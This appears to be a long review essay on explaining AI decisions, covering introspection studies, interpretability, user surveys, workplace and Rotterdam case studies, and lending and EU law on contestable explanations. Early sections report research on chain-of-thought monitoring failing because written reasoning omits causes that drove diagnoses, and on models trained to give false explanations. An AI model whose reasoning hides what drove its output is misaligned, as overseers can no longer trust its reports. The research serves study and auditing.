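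The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training the models on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for preferences that weren't among the examples.

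Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used this design and also examined the model's internals. They trained a larger open model only on choices and tested it at two stages. At the earlier stage, its choices followed the planted weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25, so good decisions don't guarantee accurate reports. At the later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

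A model's report could be accurate by coincidence, so Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the same parts of the network produced both the choices and the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each part of the network contributed to the two tasks. The similarity between the contributions to each task averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This is promising evidence that some reports draw on the same internal information as the decisions, but the study used simple preferences that the researchers had trained into the models.

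### Why no test shows that an account is complete

A planted cause can show that an account is false or incomplete, but not that it is complete, because the test covers only the cause the researchers chose. An account that mentions the professor's hint may still omit the effect of the order of the options or the wording of the question.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested a cause that nobody had to plant. They gave models difficult medical cases with and without the patient's sex, and calculated

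(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the patient's sex and p₀ the rate without it. If the rates were 50% and 40%, for example, at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses would have depended on knowing the sex. In cases where the model needed written reasoning to reach the diagnosis, the actual figure was at least 19%, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned that sex had mattered. The calculation can't identify which individual diagnoses depended on it.

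Bürger and colleagues accept that no explanation could list every influence without transcribing the whole computation. It should mention the key ones, but they concede that "key" is underspecified. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation omits a cause, the computation that produced the explanation may still have used that cause, and only evidence from inside the model could show whether it did.

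Looking inside a model is not always better than asking it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to follow hidden decision rules and to explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. Another AI system then tried to predict those decisions. When the explanations were true, asking worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient methods improved the accuracy of the predictions by three to five percentage points, while circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance whether it will explain itself truthfully.

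### What access settles and what it leaves open

Suppose a refused applicant suspects that the lender's model inferred her sex from other features. An auditor with full access could look for an internal signal that tracks sex, overwrite it with the value from a man's record, and check whether the model still refuses her. The auditor would have to rule out a parasite feature, but experiments could refute the applicant's claim if it were false.

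Access to a model's internals doesn't determine how detailed an explanation should be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent across inputs but look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input. A description at any level can be false even if, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues, no level is uniquely correct and the best choice depends largely on researchers' goals.

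The case for objective correctness would be much stronger if independent teams used different reasonable methods on an ordinary network and found the same algorithm, and that algorithm correctly predicted the results of new interventions. It would be weaker if two incompatible algorithms at the same level of description kept passing every test anyone could devise.

People who deny that there is a unique true explanation should reconsider if a stricter test left only one algorithm for each of the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, and identified the correct one in networks built from a known program. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving a part out. The view that truth depends on the question would be much less convincing if one level of description served engineers, auditors and rejected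 applicants equally well.

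## What studies of institutions and cultures have found

Researchers have used studies in a sales department, a health system and online surveys to examine whether one description of a model can serve different groups, such as engineers, auditors and refused applicants, equally well. They often conclude that different people need different explanations. That can mean that people prefer different explanations, that different explanations help them understand a model well enough to predict its decisions or notice its mistakes, or that it is right to give them different explanations.

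An applicant turned down by a lender might most like a friendly letter that compares her with similar customers, learn most from the lender's formula, and be entitled above all to know that the lender counted her sex against her. A survey can establish what she prefers, but finding out what she understands takes a test with right and wrong answers, and deciding what the lender owes her takes a moral or legal argument as well as facts. Good evidence shows that preferences differ, at least among Americans. The evidence on understanding is much weaker, because researchers have mostly just asked people whether they understood.

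### What people say they prefer

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) reports a survey in which 698 people in the United States rated six types of explanation across six scenarios. Complete explanations got the highest ratings overall, which is hard to reconcile with the finding in Miller's review that people expect one or two causes rather than the whole chain. For a refused loan, however, participants favoured counterfactual and contrastive explanations. This is what one would expect if truth depends on the question, since someone refused a loan has an obvious alternative in mind.

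Participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In their comments, 77 participants (11%) gave differing views on comparisons with other people. Some liked comparisons with typical or similar people, and others liked comparisons with people who got the opposite result. Others wanted the explanation to "focus on themselves", because everyone's circumstances are different and the AI might not take all of them into account. Eight people asked for more statistics. Two wanted professional information they could learn from, not just familiar factors such as BMI or blood pressure.

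All of these people lived in one country, so preferences can differ widely within one national culture. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier evidence that gender and education affect which explanations people prefer, but describes knowledge of such links as limited. The 2025 survey can't show which explanations worked best, because participants rated their own understanding. Someone who misreads a contrastive explanation of a refused loan may still rate it highly.

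### Bare numbers and training in AI

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people from an online work platform who had no knowledge of programming or AI. All were young Americans, and the two groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them.

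The first robot gave a reason for each move in ordinary language. The second only announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers. These were Q-values, the program's learned estimates of how good each possible move is. The program always picks the move with the highest value. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

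The robot that gave reasons did best overall in both groups. The AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. The people without AI training preferred the announcing robot to the one with numbers in every respect except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference. One of them judged the robot with numbers intelligent "because I could not understand" its output.

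The students, by contrast, trusted the numbers because they expected to use them to find faults. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, but many who couldn't interpret the numbers still thought they would be useful for repairs. Q-values show which move the program rates best but not why, so they would have helped less than the students thought. Training in AI did not keep people from trusting numbers too much, and may have made them more likely to.

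The first robot's success is also a reason for caution about relying on preferences. A separate language system wrote its reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud about moves they had made. The numbers came directly from the mechanism that chose the moves, so participants preferred the explanation that was less closely connected to the computation. This shows how far an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness, though it doesn't prove that the reasons were false, and labelled numbers might have done better.

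The study shows that people with different training read the same output differently, as *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) had suggested from a smaller case study. It can't show whether either group understood the robots better, because participants ranked how understandable the robots seemed and didn't have to predict their next moves. One group came from a university course and the other from a paid work platform, so AI training may not be the only difference between them.

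### What users, builders and policymakers want

Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people about transparency in general, which includes explanations. Of these, 250 use generative AI, 94 build it or products based on it, and 56 make or advise on policy. Between October 2025 and April 2026, each respondent rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, plain-language explanations and independent audits, and reported whether the AI tool they used had them.

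The three groups wanted much the same things. When asked what matters most in an AI tool, all of them put accuracy and privacy first. They differed far more over what they thought they were getting:

| Group | Average importance of the features (0 to 100) | Share of features reported as available |
|---|---|---|
| End-users | 82 | 47% |
| Builders | 84 | 65% |
| Policymakers | 83 | 60% |

Smith and colleagues define a feature's gap as its importance score minus the percentage of respondents who reported having it. The average gap was about 35 points for end-users, 22 or 23 for policymakers, and 17 to 19 for builders, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. These gaps are useful for comparing groups but hard to interpret alone. Suppose everyone rates a feature 4 out of 5, which converts to an importance score of 75, and 75% of people have it. The gap is zero, although a quarter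 of them lack something they consider important.

Some of the missing information may be available without users knowing it. Only 29% of end-users had heard of system cards, developers' descriptions of a system's tests and limits, compared with 73% of builders. The calculation also leaves out people who answered "I don't know", and 121 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available. The survey is therefore good evidence that ordinary users are less well informed, but weaker evidence that developers give them less information.

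Preferences also changed with the task. Each respondent picked the three most useful features for a low-stakes question to a chatbot and then for a more serious case. Among end-users, whose serious case was a health question, the share who picked a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Among builders, whose case was choosing a model for a product, it rose from 15% to 38%. Policymakers, whose case was using a chatbot to prepare a policy briefing, chose much as they had before. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because the policymakers were still judging a chatbot's answer and not making a regulatory decision. If so, the task may matter more than the job title, but the survey can't separate their effects because each group saw only its own serious case.

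### Claims about culture

Psychologists have repeatedly found cultural differences in how people explain human behaviour. One person might say a man robbed a bank because of his character or desires, while another might cite his economic hardship. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews studies in which Americans tended to cite factors inside the person, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited norms, roles and circumstances. Other studies found that East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did.

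Peters and Carman suspect that such differences carry over to AI, and that researchers have overlooked them. They examined 206 studies, published between 2012 and July 2022, in which researchers asked people about explanations of AI decisions. In 99 of these, the researchers didn't report where participants came from. Of the other 107, 87 (81%) sampled only Western populations. In 75 of the 107 (70%), the researchers drew at least one conclusion about people in general, such as a claim about what "users" prefer. Both were true of 63 (59%).

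Many researchers have claimed more than their samples could support. The problem extends beyond Western samples, since researchers also generalised in five of the nine studies with only non-Western participants and in seven of the 11 with mixed samples. These numbers are small, but they suggest a general habit of careless wording. The standard was strict, because one broad sentence anywhere in a paper counted as generalising. Still, in 94% of all 206 papers, the researchers gave no sign of having considered that culture might matter.

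Reviews of the research had the same fault. Peters and Carman found generalisations in 28 of 34, including Miller's.

The evidence does not show that people in different cultures need different explanations of AI decisions. Peters and Carman say that the data to decide this were lacking. None of the 206 studies compared people's responses to explanations citing a system's internal factors with their responses to explanations citing its context. The psychological findings make a cultural difference plausible, but they concern explanations of human behavior, and people may not explain software in the same way.

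It is also unclear how the psychologists' categories apply to a model. Peters and Carman classify feature attributions as internal explanations because they describe the factors inside a model that determine its decision. But if an attribution shows that a loan was refused because of low income, the reason is an economic circumstance, which the psychologists counted as external when they asked about people. Someone who prefers explanations in terms of circumstances might be satisfied with that attribution.

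Finding out whether people in different countries want different kinds of explanation requires a direct comparison between countries. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes such a comparison on a related subject, with 634 participants from the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 from China. Each participant imagined a medical, financial or educational decision and chose 11 times between two AI systems with different traits. The traits concerned ethical principles rather than types of explanation, so even a large difference between countries wouldn't show whether, for instance, Chinese patients want more contextual explanations than German patients. The Chinese participants were also recruited through a different platform, which could account for part of any difference. The same design could test preferences for explanations if the two systems differed only in how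 they explained a decision.

Smith and colleagues tried to recruit internationally, but only 12 of their 400 respondents came from low- and middle-income countries. The gap between what people wanted and what they had was 34 points in that group and 30 points in high-income countries. Smith and colleagues call this difference speculative, and it could easily be due to chance.

Even a proven cultural preference would not make every version of an explanation acceptable. Peters and Carman discuss a program called Wiski, which recommends exercises to learners. The original explanation is that Wiski "thinks" the exercise matches the learner's level. For people who prefer explanations based on external factors, they suggest saying instead that the exercise suited most other users at the same level. This alternative makes a new claim about other users, so if Wiski had only compared the learner's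 test score with the exercise's difficulty, it would misdescribe how Wiski made the choice, even if people preferred it.

### A price recommendation that sellers ignored

Studies inside organisations can show whether an explanation helps people do their work. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a large technology company that spent $5 million on a system to recommend prices for deals typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. The system was 90% accurate by the company's measure. It showed each price with the three most important features and a confidence score. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful.

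One of the researchers worked with the company for a year to find out why. The technical explanations did not help sellers decide what to do with a price. One seller asked about the confidence score, "Confidence with respect to what?" Less experienced sellers saw the system as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Experienced sellers thought they knew better than the system. Changing a recommended price meant going through audits, and new sellers didn't know how large a change was acceptable. The system was also designed as if each seller worked alone, although about five people usually served each client and often consulted one another.

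Sellers wanted to see how their colleagues had dealt with the recommendations. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues had called this kind of information "social transparency" in *Expanding Explainability* and explored it in interviews with 29 people who use or work on AI. The company's sellers started a shared spreadsheet of borderline recommendations, noting whether they had accepted each one and giving a one-line reason. It had more than 400 entries within a week, and engagement rose to 42%. After the company built the same information into the system, engagement reached 87%.

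The three listed features concern why the model recommended a price, while colleagues' notes help a seller decide whether to offer it to this client. Even a true and complete account of the model could not have been enough for that decision, because some of the relevant facts, such as what a manager will accept, were outside the model. The case is good evidence that a workplace can need explanations that no attribution method provides.

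The study by Ehsan and colleagues is weaker evidence that the new explanations improved decisions. The figures compare the sellers before and after the change, so a year of attention from researchers and management may have contributed in other ways. Sellers said they understood the system better, and Ehsan and colleagues measured how much they used it, but not whether they set better prices. If senior sellers rejected good recommendations, junior colleagues could have learned from their notes to do the same.

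The second case in the same paper is a prototype for mental-health care at a large American health system. It analysed Facebook data that patients had volunteered, and showed signs of each patient's condition to the clinicians treating them. In 13 interviews and a series of focus groups, clinicians doubted that posts reflected patients' lives and that the software could recognise the context of a post. They also worried that patients would censor themselves, and that clinicians might be liable if the tool detected a worsening condition when they could not act.

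Different clinicians wanted different information. A therapist might compare the results with relatives' reports, for example, and one team member might want to know why another had disregarded a result. These are reasonable grounds for giving colleagues different explanations of the same analysis. But the clinicians were reacting to a prototype, so the interviews show what information they expected to need but not whether it would have helped their patients.

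### Choosing whom to investigate in Rotterdam

Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help select which people on long-term benefits to investigate for possible fraud. In 2019, the model prompted 22% of these investigations. Age was the most important of its 315 features. In 2023, an investigation led by the news organisation Lighthouse Reports found that the model performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

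In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) examined what explanations could have achieved in this case. They studied audit reports, laws and the model's published code, and mapped how staff, managers, benefit recipients and the model affected one another. They then identified five hazards, using a safety-engineering method for finding ways a system's controls can fail. For each hazard, they considered whether explanations could have helped, even if they were faithful and meaningful.

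| Hazard | Could explaining the model's decisions help? |
|---|---|
| The data are biased, or some features are unsuitable | Not enough, because experts have to judge which features are legitimate |
| Staff can't interpret or question the model's results | Partly |
| Recipients don't learn that a model selected them | No, because the city has to tell them |
| Unfair selections lead to few or late complaints | Partly, by showing recipients what they could change |
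| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No, because the selection process itself has to change |

Explanations ran into difficulties even with the two hazards they could reduce. When Buszydlik and colleagues tried a standard counterfactual method on the model, some explanations changed as many as 70 features and would be useless to most recipients. They thought the kind of simple model that Rudin recommends would not have solved the problem, because hardly anyone could follow even a simple formula with 315 features. Advice about single features could be more useful. For example, the number of missed appointments was among the model's five most important features, and a recipient can try to miss fewer, though she can't change her age.

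The study analyzed documents and what could have gone wrong, so it doesn't show how recipients or staff would have used better explanations. The count of two out of five also depends on how one divides up the hazards, and Buszydlik and colleagues don't expect it to hold for every system. But where there was doubt, they assumed explanations would help, which makes the negative results more convincing.

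The case also supports giving people different explanations, and does so better than a survey of preferences could. Staff deciding whether to follow the model needed to know how it behaved across many people and where it was biased. A recipient deciding whether to complain needed to know, in words she could follow, why the city had selected her. These needs came from what each person had to do and from the city's duties to them, so they would remain even if everyone in Rotterdam preferred the same kind of explanation. The recipient first needed to know that a model had prompted her investigation. The city did not tell people this, so they had no reason to ask how the model worked.

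## What happens when an explanation is disputed

Unlike the benefit recipients in Rotterdam, many people do get an explanation, usually from the institution whose decision they may want to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that this greatly limits what a post-hoc explanation can do. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want correct diagnoses, so the company has good reason to look for the most informative explanation. The parties' interests conflict in an adversarial setting, such as when a bank refuses a loan. The bank knows the applicant may use its explanation to accuse it of discrimination, so it has reason to give her the one that is hardest to challenge.

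### Choosing among defensible explanations

If many explanations fit the decision equally well, the bank can choose the one that suits it without lying, by picking the explanation method, the settings, the comparison group or even the model. Bordt and colleagues show how much the choice of model matters, using a linear regression and a random forest that had similarly low error rates on breast-cancer data. The linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, but the random forest had none. A bank whose model behaved like the random forest could truthfully tell its customers that changing any single feature would not have reversed the decision.

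Outsiders would struggle to notice a problem from the explanations alone. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on the same data twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The SHAP charts for the two versions were hard to tell apart, although the first was 96% accurate and the second had learned nothing about cancer.

People face similar problems with explanations from other people, but they can often learn whom to trust. A doctor who keeps getting bad explanations from a software company will eventually stop believing them, which gives the company a reason to be honest. An applicant who deals with a lender only once can't give the lender that reason.

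An explanation short enough to be useful has to leave things out, and the lender decides what. Barocas and colleagues describe this choice as a new form of power, which lenders gain from explanations that were supposed to give some power back to applicants. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got a loan with $5,000 more income. To calculate that figure, the lender had to assume an interest rate, and it could have chosen the rate that suits her or the most profitable one. She may not realise that paying off a debt would have qualified her for a cheaper loan.

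Technical settings give the lender similar freedom. To find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, software has to convert different features to a common scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get the loan with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender counts the income as 1.6 years and tells her to wait a year, while the second counts it as 0.8 years and tells her to earn more. Neither conversion reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

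Even a well-intentioned lender would face what Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. To choose the most helpful explanation, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy. It could instead give her many explanations and let her choose, but with enough of them she could reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

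### What US lenders must put in a refusal letter

This choice has arisen in US credit law for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. Barocas and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

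For lenders that use a scoring system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either one.

These are the two comparison groups that gave opposite answers about the applicant with a low income and a short time in her job. If a lender scores only those two factors, the conflict hardly matters, because the letter has room for both. It matters more when there are more factors than reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for six factors, requires 74 points, and refuses an applicant who has 40:

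| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 24 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Years in job | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Payment history | 10 | 17 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Savings | 5 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Existing debt | 6 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Length of residence | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

When a rejected applicant is compared with those who just passed, her four largest shortfalls are in income, payment history, savings and existing debt. When she is compared with all applicants, they are in years in the job, length of residence, payment history and existing debt. The lender may send either list. A lender that would rather not discuss length of residence, perhaps because recent immigrants tend to score badly on it, can leave it out by using the first comparison.

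Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

These requirements rule out some explanations that researchers have defended. A letter that named two correlated features as joint reasons, as Caraker and colleagues suggested, would violate them if the lender's model had scored only one. A letter based on the version of SHAP that credits features a model doesn't use could also violate them.

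US law therefore requires an explanation to be true but not unique. This is sensible, but it does not give applicants enough information to check the lender's reasons. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Barocas and colleagues point out that a model might prefer people who have been in their job for two to four years to those who have stayed longer. An applicant who reads "length of employment" would not know whether she had changed jobs too recently or not recently enough. They also say it is unclear whether lenders use either of the two suggested methods. If lenders had to name the comparison group in the letter, applicants would at least know what the reasons were meant to explain.

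The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the amendment, lists three major changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The commentary on principal reasons was still on the CFPB's website in August.

One of the changes does affect what an applicant can do with the reason she is given. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the agency will no longer use statistical analyses of disparate impact under the Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement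 Standards* that courts may not agree with the agency's reading.

Suppose the six-factor lender's points for length of residence do put an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. The scoring formula and its effect on the minority were the same on July 20 and July 22, but the regulator changed whether it treats that effect as a possible violation of the Act.

### European rights to information

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, Article 22 adds the rights to have a person intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding in the way the articles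 are. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the GDPR contains no general right to an explanation, and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what it does require.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a disputed explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

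The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. But it might be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed if the data about her had been different.

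The Court also held that a company that thinks the information contains trade secrets must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Like the US commentary, the judgment rules out invented reasons, since the company has to explain what it actually did. But it doesn't specify which of the true reasons the company must give. A company that reports how different data would have changed the result still has to decide which data to vary, a choice that worries Barocas and colleagues. The rule on trade secrets may help more, because it lets someone other than the company see the disputed information.

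The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. The draft that Bordt and colleagues examined required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but they found no general duty to explain. Article 86 of the final Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

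Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also applies when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. An account of the system's role has to include facts that no feature attribution contains, such as whether an employee could overrule the score. But "main elements" is as open to interpretation as "principal reasons", and an organisation listing them will face the same choice of comparison.

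### How far an explanation takes a challenger

An explanation helps someone challenge a decision only if it helps show that the decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what different kinds of evidence can establish. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly, whereas one who contests the rejection thinks the lender made a mistake.

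They judge mistakes by the lender's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who will, so it approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above some threshold. This allows for four levels of error:

| Level | What the challenger can show | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged her, because she would repay | Relevant facts the model did not consider |
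| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warranted a different decision | Errors in her data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar applicant | A counterfactual explanation that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar applicant | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

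Only the top two levels give the lender grounds to reverse its decision, and the explanation methods in the study reach only the bottom two. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant it refused. If the two should have been treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the refusal.

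LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If LIME approximates the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be off somewhere near her case, but they could be off by a few points without putting her on the wrong side of the threshold. Common sense can also be mistaken. A lender may have good reason to approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who can't legally sign.

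Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data, such as a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. The applicant should be able to see her record and find out what the model would have decided with the correct values. If the decision changes, the lender can defend the original decision only by doubting its own model.

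People can also dispute a decision with information the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, for example, the student can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, taking more information into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But lenders rarely have a model that can process whatever an applicant submits, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the new facts matter.

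The third kind of evidence comes from Rashomon sets. The lender trains many models in the same way and counts how many would have approved the applicant. For a model picked at random from the set,

P(wrong decision about her) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing)

Suppose 30 of 100 models approve an applicant and 70 refuse her. If her features warrant refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if they warrant approval, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

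This is a good reason to review her case, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. The 30% is the chance of picking a model that would have approved her. If a refusal was warranted, all 70 models that refused her were right, including the one the lender used. The split between the models may be most useful to an applicant who also has other evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues interpret the GDPR as arguably already entitling people to all three kinds of evidence. They concede that training many models, answering queries and reading submissions would be expensive. They also assume that lenders want to correct their mistakes, and leave open who would provide the evidence if a lender did not want to find it.

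### Forbidden reasons and ordinary errors

An applicant refused a loan because of her sex may be able to challenge the decision as unlawful even if the model estimated her risk accurately. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a single counterfactual can be enough for such a challenge. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to demand that the employer revoke its decision. This doesn't contradict the result about the four levels, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left ethical objections out of their analysis.

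The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, whom a company rejected but would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year. That would be useful for recourse, since he can gain experience, but to challenge the decision he needs to know that his race made a difference. Recourse and contestation therefore usually need different counterfactuals, and a company that has to supply only one can choose the harmless one. Naming the main reason would not solve this, because Kenji's race might have made the difference without being the main reason.

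Checking each forbidden feature separately can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. With two yes-or-no features there are three combinations of changes to test, and with five there are 31.

Someone disputing a decision may need more evidence than a correct counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, sued after he was rejected for low-skill service jobs by employers whose software used personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to show that his illness caused the bad result and had little to do with how well he could do the job. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point. Someone else with the same test result and the same counterfactual might have no such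 reports.

In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would have been at low risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this.

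Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt relative to her income. If the bank happens to tell her which ratio would have been low enough, she may notice that hers is already lower, but she won't learn of the mistake if it tells her something else. Showing her the whole record would be easier and would work for every error she can recognise.

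Huang and Grote recommend letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. An applicant could then test whether her sex made a difference without relying on the lender to mention it. The number has to be limited because enough answers could expose the model or other people's data. Most applicants wouldn't know which questions to ask, so Huang and Grote also want case workers to help them, much as a doctor asks a patient with headaches about habits the patient hadn't thought relevant. Nobody has yet tested whether this arrangement would lead to more successful challenges, and Huang and Grote don't say how much of a burden would be acceptable.

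### Whether an imperfect explanation is better than none

Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings. Their argument is strongest when an outside examiner, such as a regulator, investigates. To check that a lender's explanations are related to its decisions, the examiner has to be able to run the model. But then she can test it for discrimination directly, using cases she chooses, and no longer needs the explanations. Seeing the source code and training data would allow more tests, but it wouldn't reveal which of several defensible explanations was correct.

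Most refused applicants can't run the model, but even an imperfect explanation can give them something to test. An applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a bankruptcy can check whether she has ever been bankrupt. If the lender cites her income, and she knows that it lent to men who earned less, she has a reason to ask for an investigation. Without any explanation, she might not know which facts the lender considered.

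Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence that is enough to trigger a review and evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. An explanation that conflicts with common sense shows only that the model is wrong somewhere nearby, which could justify a review but not a reversal. This reply succeeds if explanations only have to justify a review, and if somebody with access to the model then carries it out.

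How well an applicant can test an explanation also depends on how definite it is. "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more income" is false if the model still refuses her at the higher income. The statement that income accounted for 38% of the decision is much harder to refute, because the lender can usually find a comparison group for which it is roughly true.

The reply doesn't justify letting the lender choose what to disclose. The bank that didn't disclose how a woman's sex affected its decision gave her only true statements to test, and she might have concluded from them that it had treated her fairly. Bordt and colleagues warn that an explanation can make a decision look objective when it isn't. An applicant who can also see her record and ask her own questions is much less likely to be misled this way.

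### What a dispute can settle

Even without a theory of which explanation is best, a tribunal with access to the lender's system can find out whether a claim about the model is false. It can check whether the model scored a factor that the lender cited, and whether the applicant's record was accurate when the model used it. It can also rerun her application with a higher income or a different sex.

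Courts and regulators can also decide whether a reason is lawful, and they may change their minds even if the model stays the same, as the CFPB did about disparate impact. Their decision determines what the lender may do. Testing is still needed to find out whether the model actually depends on a factor.

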